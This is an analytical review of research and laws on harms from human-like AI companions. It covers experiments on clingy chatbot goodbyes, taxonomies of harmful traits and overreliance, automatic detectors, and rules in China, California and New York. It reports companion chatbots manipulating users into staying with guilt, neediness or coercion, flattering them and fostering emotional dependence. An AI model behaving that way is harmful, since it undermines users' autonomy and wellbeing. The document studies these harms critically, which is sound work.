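| Surprise at the user's leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

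The paper reports that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, but that figure is for the number of messages, which averaged close to zero after a polite farewell. Time spent increased at most about sixfold. An extra minute and a half does an adult no obvious harm, though it might if it happened every night and cut into sleep.

The hint worked by making people curious. The other tactics made some people angry, and their anger led them to write more, often to tell Jessie off, but not to stay longer. Enjoyment did not explain any of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. After Jessie described grabbing their arm, one person offered to come back after eight in the evening. This politeness suggests that people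 still treat chatbots socially, even if Heyselaar is right that they no longer treat desktop computers that way.

Guilt did not explain any of the effects either, which seems to conflict with Laestadius's account. But the participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, and guilt usually requires a closer relationship. The experiment did not test how the same plea would affect someone who considers the chatbot their best friend.

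In a later experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to stop using an app and to criticise it to others. Needy and coercive replies had the strongest effect, so companies have some commercial reason to avoid them. They have less reason to avoid the hint, which kept people in the conversation longest. Only 4% of those who kept writing reacted negatively to it.

### From causes through traits to harms

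Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, treat the clingy goodbye as a sign of a more general trait, which they call high attachment anxiety. They list 18 potentially harmful traits, discussing four in detail and 14 briefly. They group the traits by where they expect the most harm:

| Main harm | Traits |
|---|---|
| To the user | No natural end to the relationship; vulnerability to product shutdown; many simultaneous relationships; computational speed; exact memory; displayed emotions that differ from its actual state; a state the user can edit; copyability; obsolescence; sycophancy; unconditional amiability |
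| To the user's relationships with people | High attachment anxiety; poor handling of groups; ability to offer healthier relationships than people can; tolerance of subordination; tolerance of abuse |
| To society | Tendency to make users protective of it; persuasiveness |

The team includes specialists in computer science, psychology, law and English. They took traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and included any they found plausibly harmful. Using fiction let them consider risks that have not occurred yet, but it made the list uneven. Sycophancy is common in existing models, whereas for copyability they imagine a criminal who copies somebody's companion and demands a ransom to stop torturing it.

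Knox and colleagues arrange their claims in a graph with three columns. The left column lists eight common causes, such as commercial incentives and training data that expresses the trait. The middle column lists the traits, and the right column lists 11 harms, such as reduced autonomy and lower-quality human relationships. An arrow from one item to another means the first may cause the second.

One of the four detailed traits is "vulnerability to product sunsetting", the possibility that a company will stop supporting a companion or change it so much that its users feel they have lost it. Four of the common causes lead to it:

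1. Commercial incentives: a company may drop a product that misses its revenue target.
2. The companion's digital nature: it can't run without servers and software support.
3. Short design cycles: developers may have no time to plan for a shutdown.
4. A lack of established norms: few people expect a company to have such a plan.

Arrows lead from the trait to four harms. Users' emotional wellbeing may suffer as they grieve the loss of their companion. They may spend time and money trying to save it or move it to another service. They may feel deceived when they discover that the relationship depended on corporate decisions. If the companion was supporting someone with a serious condition, its loss could contribute to a death.

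Knox and colleagues count a person as harmed if the companion leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. In this case, the better design might come with insurance to keep the servers running or a contract that obliges the company to release its code. By this definition, a companion that cheers up a lonely person could count as harmful because a better one would have cheered them up more, although Knox and colleagues also write that failing to benefit someone is not a harm.

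The link to emotional wellbeing has the most support. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the closure of the companion app Soulmate, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Changing an app's features can have a similar effect. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 after a ban by Italy's data protection authority. Users described their companions as "lobotomized", and forum moderators posted mental health resources. People also complained of loss when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface.

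The link to deception is less convincing, because many of the users whom Laestadius and colleagues studied knew that Luka controlled Replika and still grieved when it changed.

Knox and colleagues state that all the arrows are hypotheses, and they tested none of them. Few of the arrows help to set priorities, because arrows run from both commercial incentives and a lack of norms to all four of the detailed traits, and from all four traits to reduced wellbeing, and no arrow indicates how strong an effect might be. Experiments could measure the strength of these effects. The goodbye study partly tests the link from high attachment anxiety to reduced autonomy, and it suggests that the effect on a new user is real but brief.

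### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

Nguyen and colleagues' Taxonomy of Relational Risks focuses on the person using the companion and has two parts. The first lists 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, drawn from 44 papers on people's use of chatbots. They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. The second lists 35 relational harms, drawn from 69 papers on people's relationships with each other and with AI. Twenty of these harms affect the individual, ten affect a particular relationship (with the AI or with a person), and five affect wider social life.

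Separating reliance from harm lets the researchers check whether the two occur together, as many earlier discussions assume. They applied the taxonomy to 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Three to five coders read each history, and the researchers kept a label if most of those coders agreed on it. They counted an adverse outcome as relational harm only if the conversation showed a link to the AI. A user's sadness about a bereavement would not count unless the chatbot had made it worse.

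At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 histories (63%), while relational harm appeared in 12 (10.5%).

| What the user does | Instances | Histories (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares details of private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Depends on it for emotional support | 178 | 16 |
| Defers to its judgement on emotional matters | 87 | 13 |
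| Becomes upset when it departs from its role | 42 | 8 |
| Picks up its apparent mood | 32 | 9 |
| Fears losing it or grieves over changes to it | 27 | 2 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 26 | 3 |
| Feels hurt or rejected by it | 24 | 6 |
| Describes it as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 |
| Feels less alone because of it | 7 | 4 |
| Feels less need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 |
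| Returns compulsively after trying to stop | 1 | 1 |

The two most common behaviours account for 62% of all instances, and both are a normal part of using a companion app, so it would be wrong to conclude that 63% of these people relied on AI too much. The paper's example of sharing private life is a user whose parents have been fighting. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes a problem, and that combinations and repetition matter more. Five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any of these behaviours.

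The rarity of compulsive use is also not very reassuring. Among the 63 people whose data included usable dates, half had histories spanning only two or three hours, which is too short to show someone trying to stop and failing.

The lists of behaviours and harms also overlap. Emotional dependence on the AI is one of the 14 behaviours, and "dependency" is one of the 35 harms. The two occurred together 11 times, more often than emotional dependence did with any other harm, but coders were partly labelling the same thing twice. Thirteen of the 35 harms never appeared.

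The chats did not come from Reddit, so they provide some independent support for Laestadius's account of role-taking. One woman told her AI partner that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. Others became dependent in a more practical way. One user, who had been asking for advice about her boyfriend, warned the chatbot that she would hold it responsible if the couple broke up and things went badly.

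### Detecting overreliance automatically

Five people cannot read every chat on a service with millions of users, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours. They chose three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, which they could run on their own machines without sending private conversations to another company. For each behaviour, they gave a model a definition, rules for borderline cases, and one message with up to five messages on either side, then asked it to answer yes or no to whether the message showed the behaviour. They tried this with and without worked examples, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with a majority vote among the three models.

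They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour) with recall (the share of real cases that the detector flags). A detector passed if it scored at least 0.70 for finding the behaviour and at least 0.80 on average across the yes and no answers. Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one detector that passed. No detector found any cases of the other two, compulsive return and less need to talk to other people.

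These results are promising but overstate performance. The researchers tried many set-ups on the same data and reported the best for each behaviour. A perfect score for "feels less alone" is based on only seven instances. More importantly, one in five messages in each test showed the behaviour, a far higher share than in real conversations.

That difference can have a large effect. In the test mix, a detector that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2.5% of other messages would be right in nine out of ten of its flags. But in the whole collection, only 16 of 12,726 user messages described the AI as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable. The same detector would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 318 others. The true number of false alarms might be lower, because the tests deliberately included many messages that were easy to confuse with real cases. Nguyen and colleagues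 acknowledge that they have not established precision at realistic rates.

None of the detectors looks for the 35 harms, so a flag means at most that a user is behaving in a way that sometimes accompanies harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend mild responses. For example, if a user keeps deferring to the chatbot, it could ask what they think before giving an opinion. They also warn that such monitoring requires a company to analyse its users' most intimate conversations, and that the company could use the results to keep people engaged.

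### Where the three taxonomies disagree

One of the donated chats shows how differently the taxonomies treat the same event. A man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked for his name. He replied angrily that he was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening. In Zhang's taxonomy this is disregard, a fault in the chatbot's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues classify the man's reaction, as distress at an AI that has departed from its role. None of Knox's 18 traits fits well, because Knox's concern about memory is that a companion's might be too good.

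The taxonomies also differ on how warm a companion should be. Zhang and colleagues treat dismissing a user's feelings as a breach of the relationship's rules, which suggests that a companion should be more attentive. Knox and colleagues worry that users of a companion that is always friendly may lose their tolerance for friction with other people. A developer could try to satisfy both with a companion that listens carefully and sometimes disagrees, but Nguyen and colleagues would still want to know whether users had begun to prefer it to their friends.

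The studies also treat role-play differently. Most of the physical aggression that Zhang and colleagues found, and much of the sexual misconduct, took place in imagined scenes. The team counts these scenes because they can upset people or make violence seem normal. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 chat histories that consisted only of role-play, because a character's words may not reflect the user's feelings. Both decisions are defensible, but Zhang's totals include scenes that some users enjoyed, and Nguyen's method would exclude someone who became dependent on a companion entirely through a shared story.

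The three taxonomies also require different evidence of harm. Knox and colleagues require only a plausible path to harm, Zhang and colleagues require an example of behaviour that could cause it, and Nguyen and colleagues require an adverse outcome in the conversation. The last standard is the strictest, but it misses people who suffer without telling the chatbot, including anyone who has stopped using it.

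The disagreement matters in practice when a relationship with a companion ends. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could leave as part of a happy story, perhaps to explore other activities or relationships, so that the user feels less guilt. A coder using Zhang's taxonomy might well label that farewell infidelity or disregard, and one using Nguyen's could record the user's grief as a relational harm. None of the three papers tests whether people would find such an ending easier than an abrupt shutdown.

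## Two wider taxonomies: hazards named by technology workers and a review of 21 concerns

The companion taxonomies deal with interactions between a chatbot and its user. Human-like output also causes problems for people who have no relationship with the system, such as an employee who must decide whether a document is genuine. Two wider taxonomies cover these people too. Díaz and colleagues at Google Research built one from conversations with technology workers, and the other, by Freire and colleagues, most of them at Sorbonne University in Paris, is based on published research.

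### What technology workers call human-like

In October and November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, Díaz and colleagues held seven online focus groups with 30 technology workers in the United States. The participants were seven product managers, six machine-learning engineers, six user-experience designers or researchers, five technical writers or content strategists, three policy analysts and three communications managers. Only four worked on model training. The researchers also wanted people who use generative AI at work or deal with its effects, because they expected such people to know about a wider range of risks.

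The first group mixed several professions, and each later group had only one. The moderators gave examples of technology that people call human-like but did not define the term. Participants then voted on six deliberately blunt statements, one of which was that their work had clear guidelines on human-likeness, and discussed their votes. Each session took about two hours.

The researchers found five meanings of "human-like" in the transcripts:

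1. **Interaction dynamics.** A chatbot responds over many turns, adapts its tone and apologises for mistakes.
2. **Conversational input.** It accepts questions in ordinary language, while older search engines and voice assistants needed carefully chosen words.
3. **Human-like output.** Its text reads as though a person wrote it. One content manager thought ChatGPT's comma errors made it seem more human, because people make the same ones.
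4. **Task sophistication.** A system does something that used to require a person. A product manager gave Tesla's self-driving as an example, and an engineer named AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because it defied expectations.
5. **Anthropomorphising.** People see human traits whatever the design. One product manager described naming work projects to give them a personality.

Only the fifth is anthropomorphism. The fourth hardly fits the idea of features that imitate people, because a company could not remove the driving from a self-driving car as it could remove the apologies from a chatbot. Díaz and colleagues call "humanlikeness" and "anthropomorphism" suitcase words, because people pack different meanings into them. An instruction to make a product less human-like is therefore of little use to a developer unless it names the features to change. One engineer in the study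 doubted that anybody could write guidelines for human-like AI without first defining what it means to be human.

### Six hazards

One of the six hazards participants described is the extra labour of managing human-like systems. A policy analyst had worked at a transport start-up where fraudsters used generative AI to forge identity documents. She could not keep up with the forgeries without also rejecting genuine documents, and eventually left the job.

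The same forgeries illustrate the hazard of believable content, which people mistake for something a person made. Another policy analyst doubted that any of the usual advice on spotting scammers still worked. Typing errors and slow replies used to help people recognize scammers, but a language model can avoid both.

Miscalibrated trust was a third hazard. The content manager who noticed the comma errors also found that mistakes were easy to miss in fluent answers, and "if you're not careful you just run with it". One AI-generated suggestion was an article on how to clean a microwave's filter, which she said you can only throw away. An engineer received a Linux command that would have been dangerous to run, and felt the answer's human-like manner was misleading.

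Unequal AI literacy makes such mistakes more likely, because people who know little about AI may think a system is much more capable than it is. Participants worried about this among colleagues as well as customers. One technical writer said engineers had taught her about risks in her own use of AI that she would never have thought to look for.

User-experience workers and technical writers talked about worse user experience and social interaction. One researcher, who interviews people for her job, had a participant ask whether she was an AI. She now has to prove she is a person before anyone will open up to her. A product manager feared that the next generation would treat talking to AI as equivalent to talking to people, and would be lonely as a result.

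The last hazard is worker replacement, which worried people in communications most. They also feared that students who let AI write for them would never learn to write, and that text on the internet would become more alike.

Some of these hazards depend only loosely on human-likeness. A company can replace a copywriter with software that nobody would mistake for a person, and a wrong Linux command does the same damage if it comes from a manual. Unequal AI literacy is a difference among users that a product does not create. Díaz and colleagues recorded workers' concerns but did not test whether human-like features caused the hazards.

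### Anthropomorphism as one hazard among several

Based on the focus groups, Díaz and colleagues place other hazards alongside anthropomorphism. In their account, human-like features can therefore cause harm even if nobody anthropomorphises the AI.

The forged documents illustrate this best. A clerk accepts a forged driving licence because it looks genuine, not because the licence or the program behind it seems to have feelings. Neither telling users that they are talking to a machine nor removing "I" from a chatbot's replies would have helped the policy analyst at the start-up.

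The hazards may also affect one another. Díaz and colleagues suggest that people's knowledge of AI influences how much they anthropomorphise it, and that anthropomorphism may in turn create extra work. But teaching people about AI may not make them anthropomorphise it less. Freire and colleagues cite a finding that, after week-long workshops in programming conversational AI, students thought Amazon's Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, but did not find it significantly less human-like.

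This account has a practical advantage, because a team can measure a feature's effect on each hazard separately. For example, it could test whether a chatbot's icon or the pitch of a synthetic voice affects how well users' trust matches the system's reliability. If a feature had little effect on any hazard, the team could turn to something else.

However, a driving licence imitates an official document, not a person. If "human-like" includes everything that only people used to make, it describes nearly all generative AI, and the taxonomy no longer has a distinct subject. The cloned voices in Hutiri's taxonomy are a better example of the same point because they are human-like in the ordinary sense. Grandparents who send money to a fake grandchild respond to an imitation of a person, but they do not attribute a mind to a machine, because they do not know a machine is involved.

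### Who notices which hazard

Of the 35 quotes that explicitly discussed hazards leading to abuse and fraud, 27 came from policy workers. The study lists only three policy analysts, so the other 27 participants contributed eight such quotes. Díaz and colleagues might have heard very little about fraud without the policy analysts.

Communications workers and content writers talked about factual errors more than any other hazard, and worried that these would harm a company's reputation. Engineers tended to treat human-likeness as one aspect of a model's quality.

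These counts suggest that a list of hazards depends heavily on who helps to write it. Díaz and colleagues point out that engineers create most evaluations of AI systems, so a company may never test for a hazard that mainly policy analysts notice. The counts don't measure how serious fraud is, because people who deal with fraud all day will naturally talk about it when they have two hours together, and one talkative participant can fill much of a transcript.

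Their own list has the same weakness. Its six hazards do not include emotional dependence, and they did not recruit people as parents, therapists or users of AI companions. The closest they came was the product manager's fear of a lonely generation, and they note that such worries had less to do with participants' professional experience. Zhang and colleagues, who started from companion chats, have categories for control and infidelity but none for extra labour, so each taxonomy would be a poor checklist for the other's subject.

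### Twenty-one concerns in five groups

Freire and colleagues drew on philosophy, psychology and computer science, so their taxonomy depends less on any one workplace. It sorts 21 concerns into five groups by where each mainly arises. The table lists the main concerns.

| Group | Main concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Overestimating a system's abilities; miscalibrated trust; accepting answers without scrutiny; illusions of understanding | Scientists mistake a program's better predictions for a better understanding of their subject |
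| Affective | Over-attachment; misplaced empathy; unsafe replies about self-harm; emotional manipulation | A tester tells GPT-4o's voice mode, "This is our last day together" |
| Human agency | Sycophancy; loss of cognitive skills; reduced autonomy | Someone who lets a chatbot do most of their writing gets less practice at it |
| Normative | Misplaced blame; rights or moral status for machines; people seeing themselves as machine-like | After a crash, people discuss a self-driving car's poor judgement and overlook its maker |
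| Societal and institutional | Commercial and political manipulation; weaker human oversight; hype; misplaced fears | A friendly persona draws attention away from the data a company collects |

The normative group covers matters that most of the other taxonomies leave out. It includes the false sense of responsibility that Akbulut and colleagues describe, and the effect on blame when people talk about software as if it made its own decisions. Freire and colleagues cite a study by Petersen and Almor, who found that describing an AI system as an agent rather than an instrument affects how people divide responsibility between the system and its creators. The societal group includes companies' commercial motives, which Maeda and Buening accuse safety research of neglecting. It also includes "humanwashing", a term modelled on "greenwashing" that means presenting an AI product as friendlier or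 more harmless than it is.

Such a broad list mixes different kinds of concern. Sycophancy is a behaviour of a model, the loss of skills is a harm to a person, and hype is a feature of public debate. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that their groups overlap, and they warn that concerns given equal space in their diagram are not necessarily equally common or severe. The taxonomy therefore cannot be used to judge whether self-harm is a greater worry than exaggerated marketing. The number 21 also means little, because theirs is a narrative review, which discusses selected research without searching for all of it systematically.

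The concern about autonomy rests on a philosophical argument by Marchegiani. He argues that conversations with AI are likely to undermine users' autonomy because they are likely to make users falsely believe that AI has human-like attributes, and such beliefs undermine autonomy. For example, someone who stays at home to comfort a companion app they believe is lonely wants to help a friend, but their action does not help anybody.

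The first premise is more doubtful. Many people respond socially to a chatbot while knowing that it is a program, as some of ELIZA's users did. They may hold no false belief, in which case the argument does not apply to them. Their autonomy could still suffer in other ways, for example if a clingy goodbye from the chatbot keeps them online when they meant to leave.

The evidence for some other concerns has little to do with human-likeness. On the loss of skills, Freire and colleagues cite an experiment on real roads. Drivers who followed audiovisual directions were worse at orienting themselves and recognising the route than drivers who used a paper map. The drivers who followed directions had delegated the navigation, and it probably made little difference whether the device seemed human. A survey by Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more often did worse on critical thinking. The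 survey measured both at the same time, so people with weaker skills may have used AI more.

Hoes and Gilardi found that vivid stories about superintelligent machines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current problems. This counts against a concern on Freire and colleagues' list, which critics have raised, that such stories distract people from present harms. Freire and colleagues cite the study but point out that the stories might still influence what governments and funders pay attention to.

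### The evidence on bad advice

The epistemic group depends on the idea that people who see a mind in a chatbot will trust it too much. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) looked at which of the mental traits people attribute to a chatbot go with taking its advice. They asked 410 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of ten states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own.

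People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent were more likely to switch to its answer when it disagreed with them, while those who thought it had more capacity for feeling were slightly less likely to. People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take more of its advice. Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT than other people did, but took less of its advice.

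These results fit the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, in which a chatbot's competence affected trust much more than its warmth did. The results suggest that a chatbot's apparent feelings and its apparent knowledge create different risks.

Colombatto and colleagues measured people's beliefs without trying to change them, so the beliefs may not have caused the advice-taking. Some participants may have rated ChatGPT as intelligent because it had given them good advice in the past. The advice in the study was also about country populations, where feelings are no help, and the researchers suggest that apparent emotions could matter more for advice about relationships or mental health. The intelligence ratings may not all have measured anthropomorphism either, since someone could rate ChatGPT highly for memory while thinking of it as a good database.

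The advice in this study really came from earlier participants, and it was right only 62% of the time. On average, following it neither helped nor harmed people, because they were right about as often on their own.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides stronger evidence that AI can lead people into error, based on three experiments with 1,372 participants. The paper studies "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own judgement. It distinguishes this from handing a limited task to a tool such as a calculator.

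The participants took an adapted version of a test on which people tend to give quick but wrong answers. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Participants with access to the chatbot used it on more than half of the questions.

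In the first experiment, access to accurate AI raised the share of correct answers by 25 percentage points compared with having no AI, while faulty AI lowered it by 15 points. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they were wrong. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave rewarded correct answers and gave feedback after each question. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%.

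Relying on a chatbot like this can be sensible. If both effects stayed the same size, people would do better with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but don't fully capture how people use AI in ordinary life.

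Freire and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three experiments tested the effect of human-like cues. A plain search box that returned the same wrong answers might have misled people just as often. Cognitive surrender therefore has good experimental support as a risk of using AI, but its inclusion in a taxonomy of anthropomorphism is based on a plausible guess.

The same is true of much of the taxonomy. Freire and colleagues admit that few of the studies they review directly manipulate anthropomorphic framing, and that much of the evidence comes from brief tasks or one-time surveys. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* similarly found that ethical work on human-like chatbots mostly emphasises risks, and that little research connects observed effects to practical guidance.

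Experiments on particular cues have had mixed results. Freire and colleagues cite one by Cohn and colleagues in which changing "the system" to "I" did not make a chatbot seem more human overall. In another, by Park and colleagues, expressions of empathy made a chatbot seem more human if it presented itself as a chatbot, but not if it had a human name. The effect of one feature may therefore depend on the others present, and a list that treats each feature separately will not show this.

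### Classifying situations instead of harms

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) also propose five categories in *Situating Vulnerability*. They classify the situations in which a caring reply from a human-like system is likely to do serious harm, because the same sentence might comfort one user and strengthen another's delusion.

| Situation | How a caring reply can do harm |
|---|---|
| Physical | It soothes someone in danger and so delays their search for help |
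| Emotional | Repeated reassurance increases the need for more |
| Cognitive | Agreement seems to confirm a false belief |
| Autonomy | Decisions gradually pass from the user to the system |
| Relational | The relationship with the AI crowds out relationships with people |

The emotional and relational situations roughly match Freire's affective group, the cognitive situation matches the epistemic group, and the autonomy situation matches human agency. Physical danger has its own category, whereas Freire and colleagues put self-harm under affective risks. The framework has no equivalent of Freire's normative or societal groups because it is meant to guide how a system responds to its user.

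Xu and colleagues developed the categories as an alternative to special rules for vulnerable groups. In their example, separate rules for old, ill and isolated people might conflict for a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Such rules would also miss somebody outside these groups who has just gone through a divorce. The framework still gives children extra protection from the start. A child may learn what to expect from a relationship through thousands of ordinary chats, none of which would look dangerous by itself.

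Xu and colleagues also argue that harm usually builds up over a relationship, so a warm system and a cooler one can do the same harm if both are available without limit. That may be true of some users, but in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached to warmer versions of a chatbot than to colder ones used on the same daily schedule. This suggests that a system's manner has some effect apart from its availability.

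The framework would be difficult to put into practice. A system would have to detect signs of growing attachment, which appear only across many conversations. It would also have to let each assessment of the user expire, so that a passing difficulty does not become a permanent label, but a system that discards its assessments may miss a change that takes months. Xu and colleagues describe the five situations as a heuristic and accept that current systems cannot reliably do what the framework requires.

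## Harms named in laws on human-like AI

A legislature has to define its categories precisely enough for companies to know what to change and for courts to decide whether they changed it. China, California and New York have adopted rules on AI companions since 2025. Their lists of harms are shorter than those in the research taxonomies and mix outcomes such as suicide with behaviours such as flattery and features such as memory.

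### China's measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on 27 December 2025. It issued the final Interim Measures with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and another law firm, Latham & Watkins, summarised it in English in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

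The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. Article 8 lists what providers may not do. Some of it has little to do with human-likeness, such as the ban on content that goes against "socialist core values". The more relevant prohibitions are on:

- encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide or self-harm, and verbal abuse that damages a user's dignity or mental health
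- extracting private information
- giving minors content that could lead to dangerous imitation, extreme moods or bad habits
- catering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships
- manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests

The fourth item combines sycophancy, dependence and the loss of human company in one prohibition, and it is unclear whether dependence alone would violate it. Latham & Watkins join the parts with "and", while Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools* (2026) treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. If all the parts are required, a company could defend itself by showing that a dependent user still saw friends.

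Other articles require a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbid it from obstructing the exit by continuing the conversation. This would rule out many of the replies companion apps use to keep users from leaving. A provider that closes a service must give notice, in advance if it can. Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and prominently notify users who show signs of dependence that the content is AI-generated. If a user is clearly in danger of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

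The draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide, but the final text does not. The draft also banned services that imitate an older user's relatives, which the final text allows. The rules for minors became stricter. The draft permitted emotional companionship with a guardian's consent, but the final text bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18 and requires a guardian's consent for children under 14 to use other human-like services.

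The final text also added fines, which can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. That is very little for a large technology company, so the power to order a service to stop is probably the stronger deterrent.

Companies acted before any fines were imposed. Just Security reports that Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest consumer AI apps, shut down their user-built characters around the July deadline, after about ten days' notice. Some users mourned characters modelled on dead relatives. A rule against emotional dependence led to the kind of loss that Knox and colleagues describe under product sunsetting.

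It may also have moved some of the dependence to other apps. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app, and smaller apps kept running. Xu and colleagues warn of this kind of displacement, because people don't gain human support by losing a warm chatbot.

### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The enacted text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), names far fewer harms than China's Measures. It has three main requirements:

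1. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking a companion chatbot was human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is not.
2. The operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services.
3. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct.

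One legislative analysis of California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *SB 243*, 2025) describes the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but the enacted text mentions neither manipulation nor dependence. An earlier version required regular independent audits, according to another analysis (California Legislature, *SB 243*), but the enacted text does not. Child-safety groups including Common Sense Media withdrew their support because of "industry-friendly exemptions", ArcaMax reported.

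Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the operator had become better at noticing it.

California has since added further protections for children through SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. It limits minors' time with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Another bill, SB 300, would amend SB 243's main duties. It was before an Assembly committee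 in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

### New York's two laws

New York's first law took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects users of any age. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701* reproduces the section that requires operators to refer users to crisis services if they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Operators must also state that the user is not communicating with a human. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

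The second law is very different. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bans 12 types of "unsafe" feature for users under 18. They include output that:

- suggests the system is human, is alive or has human emotions
- implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure
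- presents personal opinions or makes emotional appeals
- flatters the user or is sycophantic
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse

This is the only one of the four laws that closely resembles a taxonomy of human-like features. Several of its items correspond to behaviours that AnthroBench measures, such as claiming to have emotions and talking of a relationship with the user, so a developer could use existing tests to look for some violations. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer manner increased attachment, which gives some support for restricting these features, but the participants were adults.

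Less evidence supports the ban on memory, which prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal life that it acquired in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. In the same trial, access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes. Read literally, the rule would stop a chatbot from considering that a child had written about self-harm the day before.

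The ban on professional relationships may also prohibit some useful products. Just Security reports that when Maoxiang's minor mode is on, the only characters left are a homework helper, two teachers and a tutor. A New York company might break the law by offering an AI "physics teacher" like the one Chinese children can still talk to.

An operator must establish that a user is an adult before providing any of the banned features, so adults will face age checks too. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer at least one method that does not rely on government identification. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so the penalty for two violations could exceed China's largest fine.

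### Which harms the laws name

In the table, "in part" means that a law restricts something that could lead to the harm but does not name the harm. These entries are judgements, and a court might read some provisions differently.

| Harm or hazard | China | California SB 243 | New York 2025 | New York 2026 (minors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaking the system for a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
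| Sexual content | Yes | For minors | No | Yes |
| Emotional dependence | Yes | No | No | In part |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Damage to human relationships | Yes | No | No | In part |
| Manipulated decisions | Yes | No | No | In part |
| Loss of privacy | Yes | No | No | In part |
| Excessive use | Yes | For minors | No | In part |
| Disordered eating or drug abuse | In part | No | No | Yes |

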